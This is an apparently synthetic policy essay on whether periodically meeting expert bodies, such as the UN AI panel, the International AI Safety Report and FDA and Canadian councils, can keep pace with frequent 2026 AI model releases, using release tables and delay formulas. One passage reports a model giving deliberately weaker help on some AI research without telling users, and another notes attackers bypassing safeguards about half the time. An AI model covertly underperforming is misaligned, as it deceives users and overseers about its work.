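# Can small expert committees that meet periodically keep pace with AI deployment?

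## What the expert bodies are and what keeping pace would mean

AI companies, governments and the United Nations take advice on artificial intelligence from groups of outside experts. Such a group usually has a few dozen members or fewer, most of them with other jobs, and it meets every few weeks to every few months. A standing advisory body is one that continues from meeting to meeting and gives advice, usually without power to decide. A release, meaning any change that gives users a new or altered AI model or feature, can come on any day of the year, and companies do not announce all of them. Whether experts who meet periodically can be useful when products change this way depends a good deal on what they are expected to do.

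The bodies differ in who picks the members and where the advice goes. A company can choose its own experts. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI announced a council to advise on ChatGPT and its effects on users, while keeping responsibility for every decision. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight founding members, from psychology, psychiatry and neighbouring fields. A government can appoint a committee, as the United States did with the National AI Advisory Committee, which first met in 2022 and was set up to advise the president. Governments also bring experts together to write a single report, such as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), but these groups are not standing bodies. Legislators can also establish a panel by law. The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts,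 who can alert regulators to risks from general-purpose models.

International expert bodies are the newest kind. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and in February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. The panel assesses existing research and reports once a year. According to the United Nations, it will not set or enforce rules.

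### Five jobs, five deadlines

Sponsors give these bodies at least five jobs, often several at once, and "fast enough" means something different for each.

One job of an expert body is to foresee kinds of risk, such as lonely teenagers coming to depend on a chatbot or criminals using a coding model to break into hospital computer systems. A body keeps pace at this job if it describes a risk before the products that pose it are common. Such a description can stay relevant through many model releases, so experts who spend a year on it may still finish in time.

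Reviewing a product before release has a much harder deadline. Reviewers have only the notice period, the time between learning of a planned release and the release itself. If they need longer, they end up reviewing something the public already uses. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that laboratories publish two numbers for each new generation of their most advanced systems: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team with full access took to finish a review whose contents the team had fixed beforehand. The proposal allows the review to take longer than the build. Its main concern is "review debt", which builds up when a laboratory trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the important uncertainties and incidents of the last one.

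A backlog grows when each review takes longer than the time between new models. If a company has a new model ready every six weeks and its one review team needs eight weeks per model, each model waits two weeks longer than the one before. The tenth waits 18 weeks for its review to start, unless a second team joins or the reviewers start skipping parts of the work.

Noticing problems in use is different again, because the time to respond starts running before anyone knows there is a problem. The evidence is in complaints, usage records and odd conversations, which arrive daily and mostly stay inside the company. Once somebody has noticed a problem, judging what to do means weighing one harm against another, such as whether blocking all talk of suicide protects users or abandons them. A group of experienced outsiders may well do this better than the product team.

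An expert panel also needs public legitimacy. People will more readily accept a decision that affects them if they think that those who advised on it were competent and fair. An international panel needs legitimacy with governments too, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that they grant it to institutions they see as responsive and representative. Scientific credibility, however, depends on independence from those same governments, and reconciling the two takes time. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model, has representatives of 195 states approve its summaries line by line, and *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) puts its whole cycle at five to seven years. Much of that time goes into securing governments' support, so a panel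 that skipped line-by-line approval would be quicker, but governments would have less reason to stand by the result.

### Detection lag and response lag

The delay in dealing with a problem that occurs after release can be split into two parts. Detection lag is the time from when the problem first occurs to when someone able to act recognises it. Response lag is the time from that recognition to a decision that changes the product or its use.

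In an invented example, a company updates its chatbot on 1 March, and the chatbot starts recommending excessive doses of a children's painkiller to parents who write in Portuguese. Complaints come in slowly, and a different support worker files each one. On 29 March a safety manager reads a dozen of them together and sees the pattern, so the detection lag is 28 days. She wants advice on whether to withdraw the update or only block questions about medicines. The company's advisory council next meets on 20 April, and the company withdraws the update on 24 April, so the response lag is 26 days. An emergency call with the council on 30 March might have shortened users' exposure to the wrong doses by about three weeks, but it would not have shortened the detection lag, because no council member had seen the complaints.

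*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction for robots and the public institutions that oversee them. It separates the time until effects become reliably visible from the time until institutions respond to a verified signal. Two of its refinements also apply here. First, a response counts only if it has consequences, such as a changed obligation or a formal review, so a public statement or a preliminary consultation does not end the lag. Second, an institution may respond quickly to every case it knows about and still have a long overall lag if most cases go unreported.

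### Why the experts may come too late

The worry that institutions lag behind technology long predates chatbots. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) attributes the slowness in the United States to the procedures that have accumulated around rulemaking, including cost-benefit analysis, environmental assessment and executive review. A lawsuit is also nearly certain, so agency lawyers draft with an imagined judge in mind. By the time a rule is issued, the problem it was meant to address has changed.

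Statutes age too. Dickinson's example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with sophisticated hackers and government machines in mind. Ten years later Congress extended it to practically every computer on the internet. In 2021 the Supreme Court had to decide whether a police officer had broken it by looking up a licence plate for private reasons in a database he had permission to use. (He had not, by six votes to three.)

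With AI the same thing can happen within a couple of years. Some current rules single out models whose training used more than a set amount of computing. Developers have since learned to improve performance by using more computing when the model generates an answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this may make such thresholds less effective.

An advisory committee has fewer of these burdens than a regulator. Its advice seldom binds anyone, so there is little to challenge in court. But it still meets on a schedule and has to learn what is happening before it can give sensible advice.

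David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma about that second need in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. This is largely because users and institutions adjust to the technology and, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, groups with an interest in its continuance grow up around it and obstruct control.

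A 2018 commentary, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, treats Collingridge's dilemma as in a sense the same as the pacing problem. The two overlap but need different solutions. A quicker institution solves the problem of slow procedure, but in the early stage, when nobody yet knows what the harms are, a committee that met daily would be no better off than one that met twice a year. Collingridge's own remedies, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected, have little to do with speed. He wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, to prefer technologies that tolerate error, and to choose ones they could still correct afterwards.

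AI products vary greatly on that last test. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can usually withdraw last week's update, so detecting a fault quickly is very useful. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes in its *Preliminary Report* that producers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, cannot revoke access or intervene against misuse. Finding a fault a month after such a release helps far less, so more depends on whoever evaluates the model before release.

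The UN panel's report, published in July 2026, restates Collingridge's dilemma for AI as the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions, but the evidence lags behind the development of AI and may come too late for those decisions. The panel is mainly concerned with this delay. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier expert assessment that the British government commissioned, used the same phrase in January 2025 with a slightly different emphasis, on the risk that early measures based on thin evidence turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary.

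In Collingridge's account, late knowledge is useless because the technology has become entrenched. UN News' *AI explained*, in its summary of the panel's report, gives a second reason why late knowledge about AI may be useless, which is that the technology may have changed by then. A careful study of how one model behaves can appear after the company has replaced that model. How much of the study still applies depends on whether it found a quirk of that model or a tendency its successors share, and experts can often tell which only after testing the successors.

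The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". One of its answers is continuous measurement, which means tracking how a system behaves with real users after release through usage data, incident reports and users' own accounts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues for rules whose first purpose is to bring evidence to light, because waiting for "enough" of it can leave policymakers unable to act. Both answers assume that governments and companies can produce evidence faster, which would shorten Collingridge's early stage but not eliminate it.

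### Too slow, or the wrong job

Some people, including experts who produce periodic reviews, conclude that periodic review is structurally too slow for AI. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in October 2025 that no single annual report could capture the pace of change, and they began publishing shorter updates between editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. Even able committee members with a good secretariat see nothing between meetings unless somebody sends it to them, and their last conclusions may no longer hold. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds the same weakness in periodic audits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that at the present rate of progress, continuous assessment by outside evaluators working with a developer is probably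 already warranted, and that cases where periodic review would do as well are likely to be uncommon.

Holding the same reviews more often means more interviews and document requests for the staff who do the safety work. Permanent outside evaluators cost money, complicate security, and may grow too close to the company. Those who favour them accept these drawbacks to avoid being months behind.

The opposing view is that the committees should synthesize evidence slowly and leave detection to others. Pouget and colleagues come closest to this view. They argue that no single institution can be inclusive, rigorous and quick, because wide participation slows the work and reliance on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest information, which companies hold. They would have the UN run a broad, multi-year process with deep government involvement, and leave the risks of advanced AI to a separate,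 faster body of scientists. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) hoped to get more breadth and speed from one structure, with an expert committee meeting monthly and working groups free to issue special reports when a topic became urgent.

Dickinson also argues for patience on legal grounds. Rules written in haste tend to entrench big firms and fit the technology badly, and the general law of fraud, negligence and contract already covers much of what goes wrong. On this view, lawmakers should not try to keep pace with the technology at all, and slow advice does less damage than premature advice.

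In the division of labour that Pouget and colleagues proposed, the fast body would report once a year, modelled on an existing report. Fourteen months later, that report's lead authors had found a year too long. This suggests that people planning expert bodies have underestimated how often the fast body must report, though it does not refute the case for slow synthesis.

The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, but it also presents the panel as an early-warning system. A yearly report can help foresee some kinds of risk, but to notice that a newly released product is hurting people, the panel would need fresh information from companies, users or investigators. The claim that detection is the job of others is reassuring only if those others exist and have someone to report to.

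## How often AI products are released and changed

During most of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta together released a new general-purpose AI model about once a week. The exact figure depends on what counts as a release. The table below lists each general-purpose language model with a new name, on the first day the public or ordinary paying customers could use it. A public preview counts, but the later finished version of the same model does not, nor does a preview limited to selected organisations. Models released by one company on the same day count as one release.

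The table leaves out models made only for images, voice, coding, biology or computer security. GPT-5.3-Codex is included because OpenAI described it as combining its coding and general-purpose models. The table also leaves out the quick chat model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI updates under the same label.

| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 5: GPT-5.3-Codex | 5: Opus 4.6; 17: Sonnet 4.6 | 19: Gemini 3.1 Pro | |
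| March | 5: GPT-5.4; 17: GPT-5.4 mini and nano | | 3: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | |
| April | 23: GPT-5.5 | 16: Opus 4.7 | 2: Gemma 4 | 8: Muse Spark |
| May | | 28: Opus 4.8 | 19: Gemini 3.5 Flash | |
| June | | 9: Fable 5; 30: Sonnet 5 | | |
| July | 9: GPT-5.6 | 24: Opus 5 | 21: Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | 9: Muse Spark 1.1 |
| August | | | 13: Gemini 3.7 Flash | 10: Muse Glimmer |
| September | 3: GPT-6 Astra; 22: GPT-6 Sol and Luna; 29: GPT-6.1 Sol | 1: Fable 5.1; 22: Opus 5.5; 28: Sonnet 5.5 | 2: Gemini 3.8 Flash | early in the month: Muse Spark 1.3 |
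| October | 26: GPT-6.1 Terra | 7: Haiku 5.5 | 13: Gemini 4 Argon | 12: Muse Wonder |
| November | 17: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 9: Fable 5.2 | 10: Gemini 4 Carbon; 12: Gemini 4 Hydrogen; 18: Gemini 4 Neon | by the 9th: Muse Ember |
| Median gap | 27 days | 21 days | about 26 days | about a month |

Most of the dates come from the developers' own records: OpenAI's *Changelog* and *Model Release Notes*, Anthropic's *Release notes*, and Google's developer log. For the last weeks, the sources are Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* and *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduce the companies' entries. The dates for Fable 5.2 and Muse Wonder come from their announcements.

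Meta's other dates are less complete. They come from Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Weiss's *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (2026), and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Muse Spark 1.2, which Outlook Business' *What Is Muse Spark 1.3?* mentions as an earlier version, is omitted because no date was available.

The four companies made 39 releases in total, with a median gap of 8 days between one release day and the next. The releases were also clustered. According to The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026), all four companies released models within 72 hours at the start of September. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted four Google models in the seven weeks to 18 November. The table includes the same four, and their general release dates span only 36 days. The pace rose during the year, with 15 releases by the end of June and 24 in the next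 four and a half months.

### How many of these need a fresh review

A committee would not need to study all 39, because many are cheaper or smaller versions of existing ones. Last Week in AI (2026) described the September releases from Anthropic and OpenAI as a series of mid-tier and cost-reduced models. Anthropic said Opus 5 came close to Fable 5 at half the price, so a committee that had already examined Fable 5 might reasonably have spent only an afternoon on Opus 5.

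If a committee reviewed only models that were roughly the most capable their company offered to the public at the time, about 20 of the 39 would remain, with six each from OpenAI and Anthropic and four each from Google and Meta. A few cases are debatable, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash. The median gap between releases across all four companies would rise from 8 days to 13. A committee that advises a single company would have much more time between releases, with a median gap of 56 days for OpenAI and 69 for Anthropic. A committee that meets every two or three months could roughly keep up with one of these companies if it heard about each model in time.

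Version numbers are a poor guide to what has changed. OpenAI described GPT-5.6, numbered as a minor update, as a "broader step change in capabilities", and released it in phases for that reason. Counting only the first model of each new generation would therefore leave out GPT-5.6. That count gives four models for the whole year, one per company: Muse Spark, Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

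Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, writes that new models are usually incremental improvements, but that occasionally one crosses what he calls an invisible line, and something that did not really work starts working. His example is from November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 turned coding agents from tools that often made mistakes into ones that programmers could use every day. Neither model began a new generation, so someone has to look at even minor releases, at least briefly, to identify those that bring major changes.

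Which releases matter also depends on the committee's purpose. Computer security experts would certainly have wanted to see GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that it was the first model OpenAI placed in the "critical" category of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's council on well-being has more reason to care how the ordinary chat model talks to lonely people, but the table doesn't include changes to that model.

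### What a list of models misses

Developers can use the current ChatGPT chat model through labels ending in "chat-latest". OpenAI updated the model behind these labels eight times between 10 February and 7 October 2026. Several updates changed its tone and style. In March, for instance, OpenAI cut back on teasing phrases that invite the user to keep going. On 29 October, it made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on the free and cheapest plans but did not change the main GPT-6 model on its Plus and Pro plans, so people on different plans could be using different versions of GPT-6.

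Users do not always learn of a change when it happens. On 10 January OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 spends reasoning before it answers, on two settings where it had found that people preferred speed. It also mistakenly reduced the longest setting available to most users, which people choose when they want more careful answers. OpenAI corrected the mistake on 4 February, 25 days later, and explained what had happened in a release note with that date. Anyone who assessed the model's reliability in December would have tested a slightly different version from the one people were using in January.

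A review can go out of date within days. GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out on 22 September. Three days later, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images and recommended that customers who used images rerun their evaluations.

New features can matter more than new models. Over the year, Anthropic extended Claude's memory of past conversations to free users, let Claude operate a subscriber's computer, and began testing a feature that links Claude to a user's bank accounts and loans. None of these required a new model, and each creates risks that a test of the model alone would not show. OpenAI's log for developers has 19 entries for October 2026, and only one of them, GPT-6.1 Terra, is in the table. Some of the others concern billing, but one is for a feature that lets a model, instead of a person, approve or refuse an agent's requests to use tools.

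Companies also alter safeguards after release. Anthropic changed both the safeguards and the availability of Fable 5 in its first month. At first the model gave deliberately weaker help with some research on AI without telling the user. After an outcry, according to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic changed this so that the model either refuses or passes the request to a weaker model, and tells the user in both cases. Anthropic also suspended all access to Fable 5 three days after launch and did not restore it until 1 July.

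Products that other firms build on these models are even harder to track. Google now redirects requests for some retired models to newer ones. Since 1 December 2026, firms whose software requests Gemini 2.5 Pro have received answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google gave a month's notice, but those firms' customers may never have heard of either model. There may be no central record of the products built on an open-weight model such as Muse Glimmer.

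Some consequences come before a model's release, and a committee that started work on the release date would miss them. In December OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, reports that both companies informed the US government and brought forward the replacement of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

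### Why rare faults matter at this scale

By September 2026, more than a billion people used ChatGPT every week. Meta said that Muse Spark and its new assistant were reaching billions of people across its apps. A change to a default chat model can reach an audience of this size at once, though not every new model does. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went only to paying users of ChatGPT.

If a billion people each had one conversation a week, a fault that appears in one conversation in 100,000 would reach about 10,000 of them in the first week. The chance of seeing a fault with rate *p* at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who held 1,000 realistic conversations before release would therefore have about a 1% chance of seeing this fault, and they would need roughly 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance.

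Good testers search for likely faults rather than picking conversations at random. An expert who knows how people in a mental health crisis talk may find in an hour what random sampling would miss, which is a strong reason to involve such experts before release. However, this kind of testing finds only the faults that somebody thinks to look for, so users will find the others after release.

### How long testers get

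Companies describe the kinds of tests they run more readily than how long the tests take. Anthropic's head of product management told Axios that, before releasing Fable 5, the company used internal safety evaluations and attacks by its own staff and by outsiders, but she did not say how many days or weeks the tests took (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

Limited previews are a partial substitute, since outsiders can find problems while few people have access. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted about two weeks, from late June to 9 July. GPT-6 Astra went first to selected organisations, with wider access due within days. Anthropic revealed its first Mythos model in April and released a Mythos-class model for general use in June, which gave security staff outside the company about two months to prepare.

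These dates cannot show whether testing time has shrunk or grown, because none of them marks when testing began. The gaps in the table cannot show this either, because a company can test several models at once. *Who Can Say No?* asks laboratories to publish their build time and independent review time, and those two figures would answer the question.

Companies that release products often can still give a committee long notice. Meta spent nine months rebuilding its AI systems before it announced Muse Spark, and could have told a committee about the model at any point in that time. A company largely chooses both the notice period, L, and the release date. For example, OpenAI says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable model in September, according to FORSMILE.

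### Whether progress itself has sped up

There is some evidence that AI progress sped up, and that companies were not just dividing the same progress among more releases. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 *The Epoch Brief* reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, against 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. The two models were released 67 days apart, and at the old rate the best score would have risen by between two and three points in that time, not five. But records on the index always rise in jumps, so a single jump is weak evidence on its own.

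The evaluation organisation METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that AI help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot easily check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also covers only one company and tasks that are easy to score. If the estimate holds more widely, a committee that meets every three months now has about as much progress to catch up on at each meeting as one that met every six months did in 2025.

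## Meeting schedules, report cycles and the delay they create

A part-time committee adds delay because problems must wait for its next meeting. If it meets every T days and someone notices a problem on a random day, the wait is equally likely to be any length up to T days, so the average is T/2. For a council that meets every 90 days, the average wait is 45 days and the longest is 90.

Members also need something to read. If staff take 14 days to prepare and circulate papers, a problem that surfaces ten days before a meeting misses it and waits for the one after. So the average problem waits 45 days until work on the next set of papers begins, and 14 more until the meeting. If the council then needs 30 days to agree on its advice and publish it, the mean delay is:

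T/2 + 14 + 30 = 45 + 14 + 30 = 89 days

For the quarterly council, the delay ranges from 44 to 134 days. Meeting more often has a limited effect because it shortens only the wait for the next meeting. A council that met every 45 days would still take about 67 days on average, and one in permanent session would take 44. If members discuss the problem at one meeting and settle their advice at the next, the quarterly council's mean delay rises to 179 days.

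These figures start from the day somebody notices the problem, so the detection lag adds to them. OpenAI released its most capable public models a median of 56 days apart in 2026, so it would often have released a new one before the council published its advice on the previous one.

Meeting schedules are a bigger problem for reviews before release. If the notice period, L, is shorter than the interval between meetings, T, the chance that a meeting falls between the notice and the launch is L/T. With two weeks' notice and a meeting every 90 days, the chance is 14/90, or about 16%, so the council would miss roughly five launches in six. If it also needs 14 days for papers, the chance of a properly prepared meeting is (L − 14)/T, which in this case is zero.

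A company can fix this by giving longer notice. With 104 days' notice, the quarterly council would always have time to prepare for and hold a meeting before the launch. That seems easier to arrange than fortnightly meetings of busy experts, though it wouldn't help with small updates that a company decides on and releases within a week.

### Where the formulas fail

The formulas apply only if the committee holds no emergency calls between meetings. An emergency call replaces the 45 days with the time it takes for enough members to join, and the papers may be cut to a two-page note.

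These estimates also hold only if release dates are unrelated to the meeting calendar. A company that wants its council's opinion can guarantee a review by scheduling the launch for the week after a meeting, while one that would rather avoid questions can prevent a review by giving its two weeks' notice the day after a meeting. But launching just after a meeting lengthens the wait for advice on faults found after the launch. These tend to show up early, when the next meeting is still almost a full interval away, so the wait is closer to T than to T/2.

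Finally, they assume equal intervals. When the gaps vary, a problem is more likely to arise in a long gap than in a short one because the long gap has more days. The mean wait is the sum of the squared gaps divided by twice the sum of the gaps. With one gap of 30 days and one of 150, the average gap is still 90 days, but the mean wait is 65 days instead of the 45 it would be with equal gaps.

### How often the bodies have met

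Irregular gaps between meetings matter a great deal in practice. The table gives the schedules of five bodies, with waits and chances calculated from actual meeting dates where there are enough of them. It omits the US National AI Advisory Committee because the committee's recent schedule and current status are unclear.

| Body | Meetings | Mean wait for the next meeting | Chance of a meeting within 14 days' notice | Does it still exist? |
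|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Advisory Council on AI | 11 between November 2021 and June 2025 | 154 days | 11% | Met in June 2025; no later meeting listed |
| AI Advisory Council of the US state of Georgia | Monthly | 15 days | 46% | Active according to its website |
| Ireland's AI Advisory Council | No published schedule | Unknown | Unknown | First term ran to January 2026; renewal unclear |
| US FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee | 20–21 November 2024; 6 November 2025 | 175 days | 4% | Yes; charter runs to October 2027 |
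| UN scientific panel on AI | First on 3 March 2026; second in-person meeting in late November | Too few dates | Too few dates | Yes |

The Canadian council advises the federal industry minister. The Government of Canada's *Meeting summaries* cover 11 meetings, all held by video, and those with recorded hours each lasted 90 minutes. From November 2021 to November 2023 the council met every 82 days on average, much like the quarterly council in the example. Two of those were ad hoc meetings in March and May 2022, when officials wanted views on coming rules for privacy and AI. The next meeting after November 2023 came 579 days later. That gap raises the mean wait for a meeting from 47 days to 154.

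The long gap may have had more to do with appointments than with the subject. The senior official chairing the November 2023 meeting thanked members for their work throughout the term, and the June 2025 meeting began with members introducing themselves. When all members' terms end together, a committee can stop meeting for a year or more while the government chooses their successors, a delay that can't be predicted from its official meeting interval.

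In November 2023 the members discussed AI safety research, testing and open-source models, and the chair recommended returning to these issues. At the next meeting, 19 months later, the agenda was the use of AI in the public service and Canada's plans for the G7.

A meeting also helps only if the subject is on the agenda. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the Canadian council next met 76 days later, on 14 February 2023. The summary of that meeting is about a proposed AI law and does not mention ChatGPT or generative AI. The council took up the subject on 14 April, 135 days after the launch, when the minister asked how to respond to researchers' concerns about giant AI experiments. It then commented on draft guidance for public servants in June and on a voluntary code for companies in September.

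Delays like these did little harm to the council's main work. Officials expected consultations on the first regulations to take about two years after the AI law passed, so a wait of two or three months for advice was a small part of that time. The same wait would be far more serious for a company deciding whether to withdraw an update.

Georgia's council is the only one in the table that meets often enough to have a fair chance of catching something at two weeks' notice. According to the State of Georgia's *AI Advisory Council Meetings*, the council reviews the state government's own use of AI and opens its meeting in the last month of each quarter to the public. The agencies buying these systems can therefore decide when to start using them, and can usually wait for next month's meeting.

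The Government of Ireland's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Advisory Council* page says the council answers specific requests from ministers and also chooses its own topics. For requests, the delay depends more on how quickly ministers ask and members can reply than on a regular schedule.

### A committee that meets when the agency calls it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a committee of outside experts on digital health. The law firm Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) says the committee was created in 2023. It first met in November 2024, to discuss how to oversee medical devices that use generative AI, from development through to use by patients. A year later it discussed generative AI devices for mental health, including what evidence the FDA should want before they go on sale and how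 to monitor them afterwards. The FDA lists no meeting since then.

Even the mental health meeting had a narrower subject than its title might suggest. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. ChatGPT and similar chatbots were therefore not the main subject, although people also use them for emotional support.

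The FDA's *Charter of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* lets the agency convene the committee as needed and does not require it to do so every year. The 175 days in the table is therefore a poor guide to how long any particular question will wait, since the FDA can call a meeting sooner if it wants advice urgently, and may not call one at all if it does not think to ask.

Once the FDA decides to call a meeting, it needs time to prepare. Covington reported on the mental health meeting 55 days beforehand, so the agency had settled the date and subject by then. It has to give public notice and screen members for conflicts of interest, which can mean reviewing their investments, jobs, grants and patents. It may also add temporary members who know the subject. Publishing the results can be much quicker. The agency's summary of the November meeting is titled *24 Hour Summary of the Digital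 Health Advisory Committee* (2025). If the council in the worked example published a summary within a day instead of 30, its mean delay would fall from 89 days to 60.

Using a smaller group would not avoid the preparations for a full meeting. The charter allows temporary subcommittees of two or more members, but they must report to the full committee and may not advise the agency directly, so their conclusions still wait for a full meeting. Money is hardly the obstacle to meeting more often, since the FDA puts the committee's yearly cost at about $191,000, including half of one employee's time.

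### How the International AI Safety Report changed its cycle

Bodies that write long reports have a second source of delay. They have to write, review and edit the text after they stop considering new evidence, and the published report then becomes more out of date until the next one appears. If a report is published P days after its evidence cutoff and a new one comes out every T days, readers of the latest report are on average P + T/2 days behind the evidence.

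The *International AI Safety Report* is the clearest example of an expert group finding its own reporting cycle too slow. Governments asked for the report at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, by 96 experts, came out in late January 2025. Writing on the full edition ended on 5 December 2024, about eight weeks before publication.

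During those eight weeks, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were well above those of any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek then released R1, which showed that models could do similar step-by-step reasoning more cheaply. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, responded with a note at the front of the report. He wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach, and told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written.

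The note was a sensible improvisation, because one person could write a page in the time it would have taken to reopen a text that 96 people had worked on. But the note could only warn readers that the assessments might be out of date, not revise them.

By the autumn, Bengio and the lead writers had given up on a purely annual cycle, and on 15 October 2025 they published the first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, covering what had changed since January. In the foreword, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that significant changes can occur within months, "sometimes weeks". For example, models from early 2024 correctly answered fewer than 5% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over a hundred fields, and by August 2025 the best models answered about 26% correctly.

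A second Key Update, published on 25 November, covered safeguards and risk management. In it, Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' protections about half the time. The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) connects it to a summit that India was hosting later that month. After 259 days with nothing new, the series had produced three publications in 16 weeks.

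It is less clear whether more updates have followed. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a web page last revised on 1 June 2026, still describes the November report as the second of two. If that was correct, no update appeared in the four months after the second full edition, while the four largest American developers released about a dozen models.

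### Did shorter reports cut the delay?

The Key Updates cut the wait between publications but apparently not the production time. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), used evidence published before December 2025, so its newest evidence was about nine weeks old on publication. The first Key Update, released in October, gave test scores as of August, a lag of six to eleven weeks. One of its headline figures was out of date on release. It put the best models' score on a well-known set of software engineering problems at over 60%, but PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) noted that the score had passed 70% since the authors finalised the text.

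The updates still shortened the delay considerably. Without them, someone who consulted the series on a random day between the two full editions would have found an account published 185 days earlier on average. The October update reduced this to 107 days for capabilities, and the November update reduced it to 128 days for safeguards. If the evidence in each publication was about 60 days old when it appeared, the updates reduced the average age of the evidence from 245 days to 167 for capabilities and 188 for safeguards, which still left readers more than five months behind.

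One drawback of the updates was their narrower scope. The October update dealt with capabilities and a few of the risks they affect, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The January 2025 edition had also covered subjects such as privacy, copyright and the environment, but neither the updates nor the second full edition brought those up to date as separate topics. The second edition covered only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

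The updates also seem to have had less outside review. For a full edition, subject experts comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 governments and international organisations. The February 2026 edition lists about 30 civil society reviewers, 18 companies and dozens of individuals. The October update names five people who commented, and the November update names three. These counts probably overstate the difference, because the government-nominated panel also gave technical feedback on the updates, and the Australian department names four Australian organisations among the contributors to the second.

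The lighter review matters more for claims that are hard to check, such as a judgement that companies' safety policies are working or that AI has barely affected employment. Such judgements benefit more from critics with different interests than test scores do, because a mistaken score is easy to spot and other researchers will correct it within days. On this reasoning, the October update lost less by being quick than a similarly quick report on the effectiveness of safeguards would have, because it was largely about what models could do.

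### The UN panel's first year

Besides its annual report, the UN panel may write thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary and update the General Assembly up to twice a year, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. It can also set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. UN officials do not review or approve its findings, so it avoids the line-by-line negotiation that slows the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

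The committee first met on 3 March 2026, 189 days after the General Assembly's resolution. Nominations had been open from late September to the end of October 2025. The first meeting was online, and in April the members were still preparing for their first meeting in person, according to *Putting humans at the centre* (Lennon and Mohamed, 2026).

On 1 July, 120 days after that first meeting, they published what they called a preliminary report, covering seven broad areas from AI science to human rights. Forty people who had just begun working together could hardly have been much faster. They had a firm deadline because governments were to discuss the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

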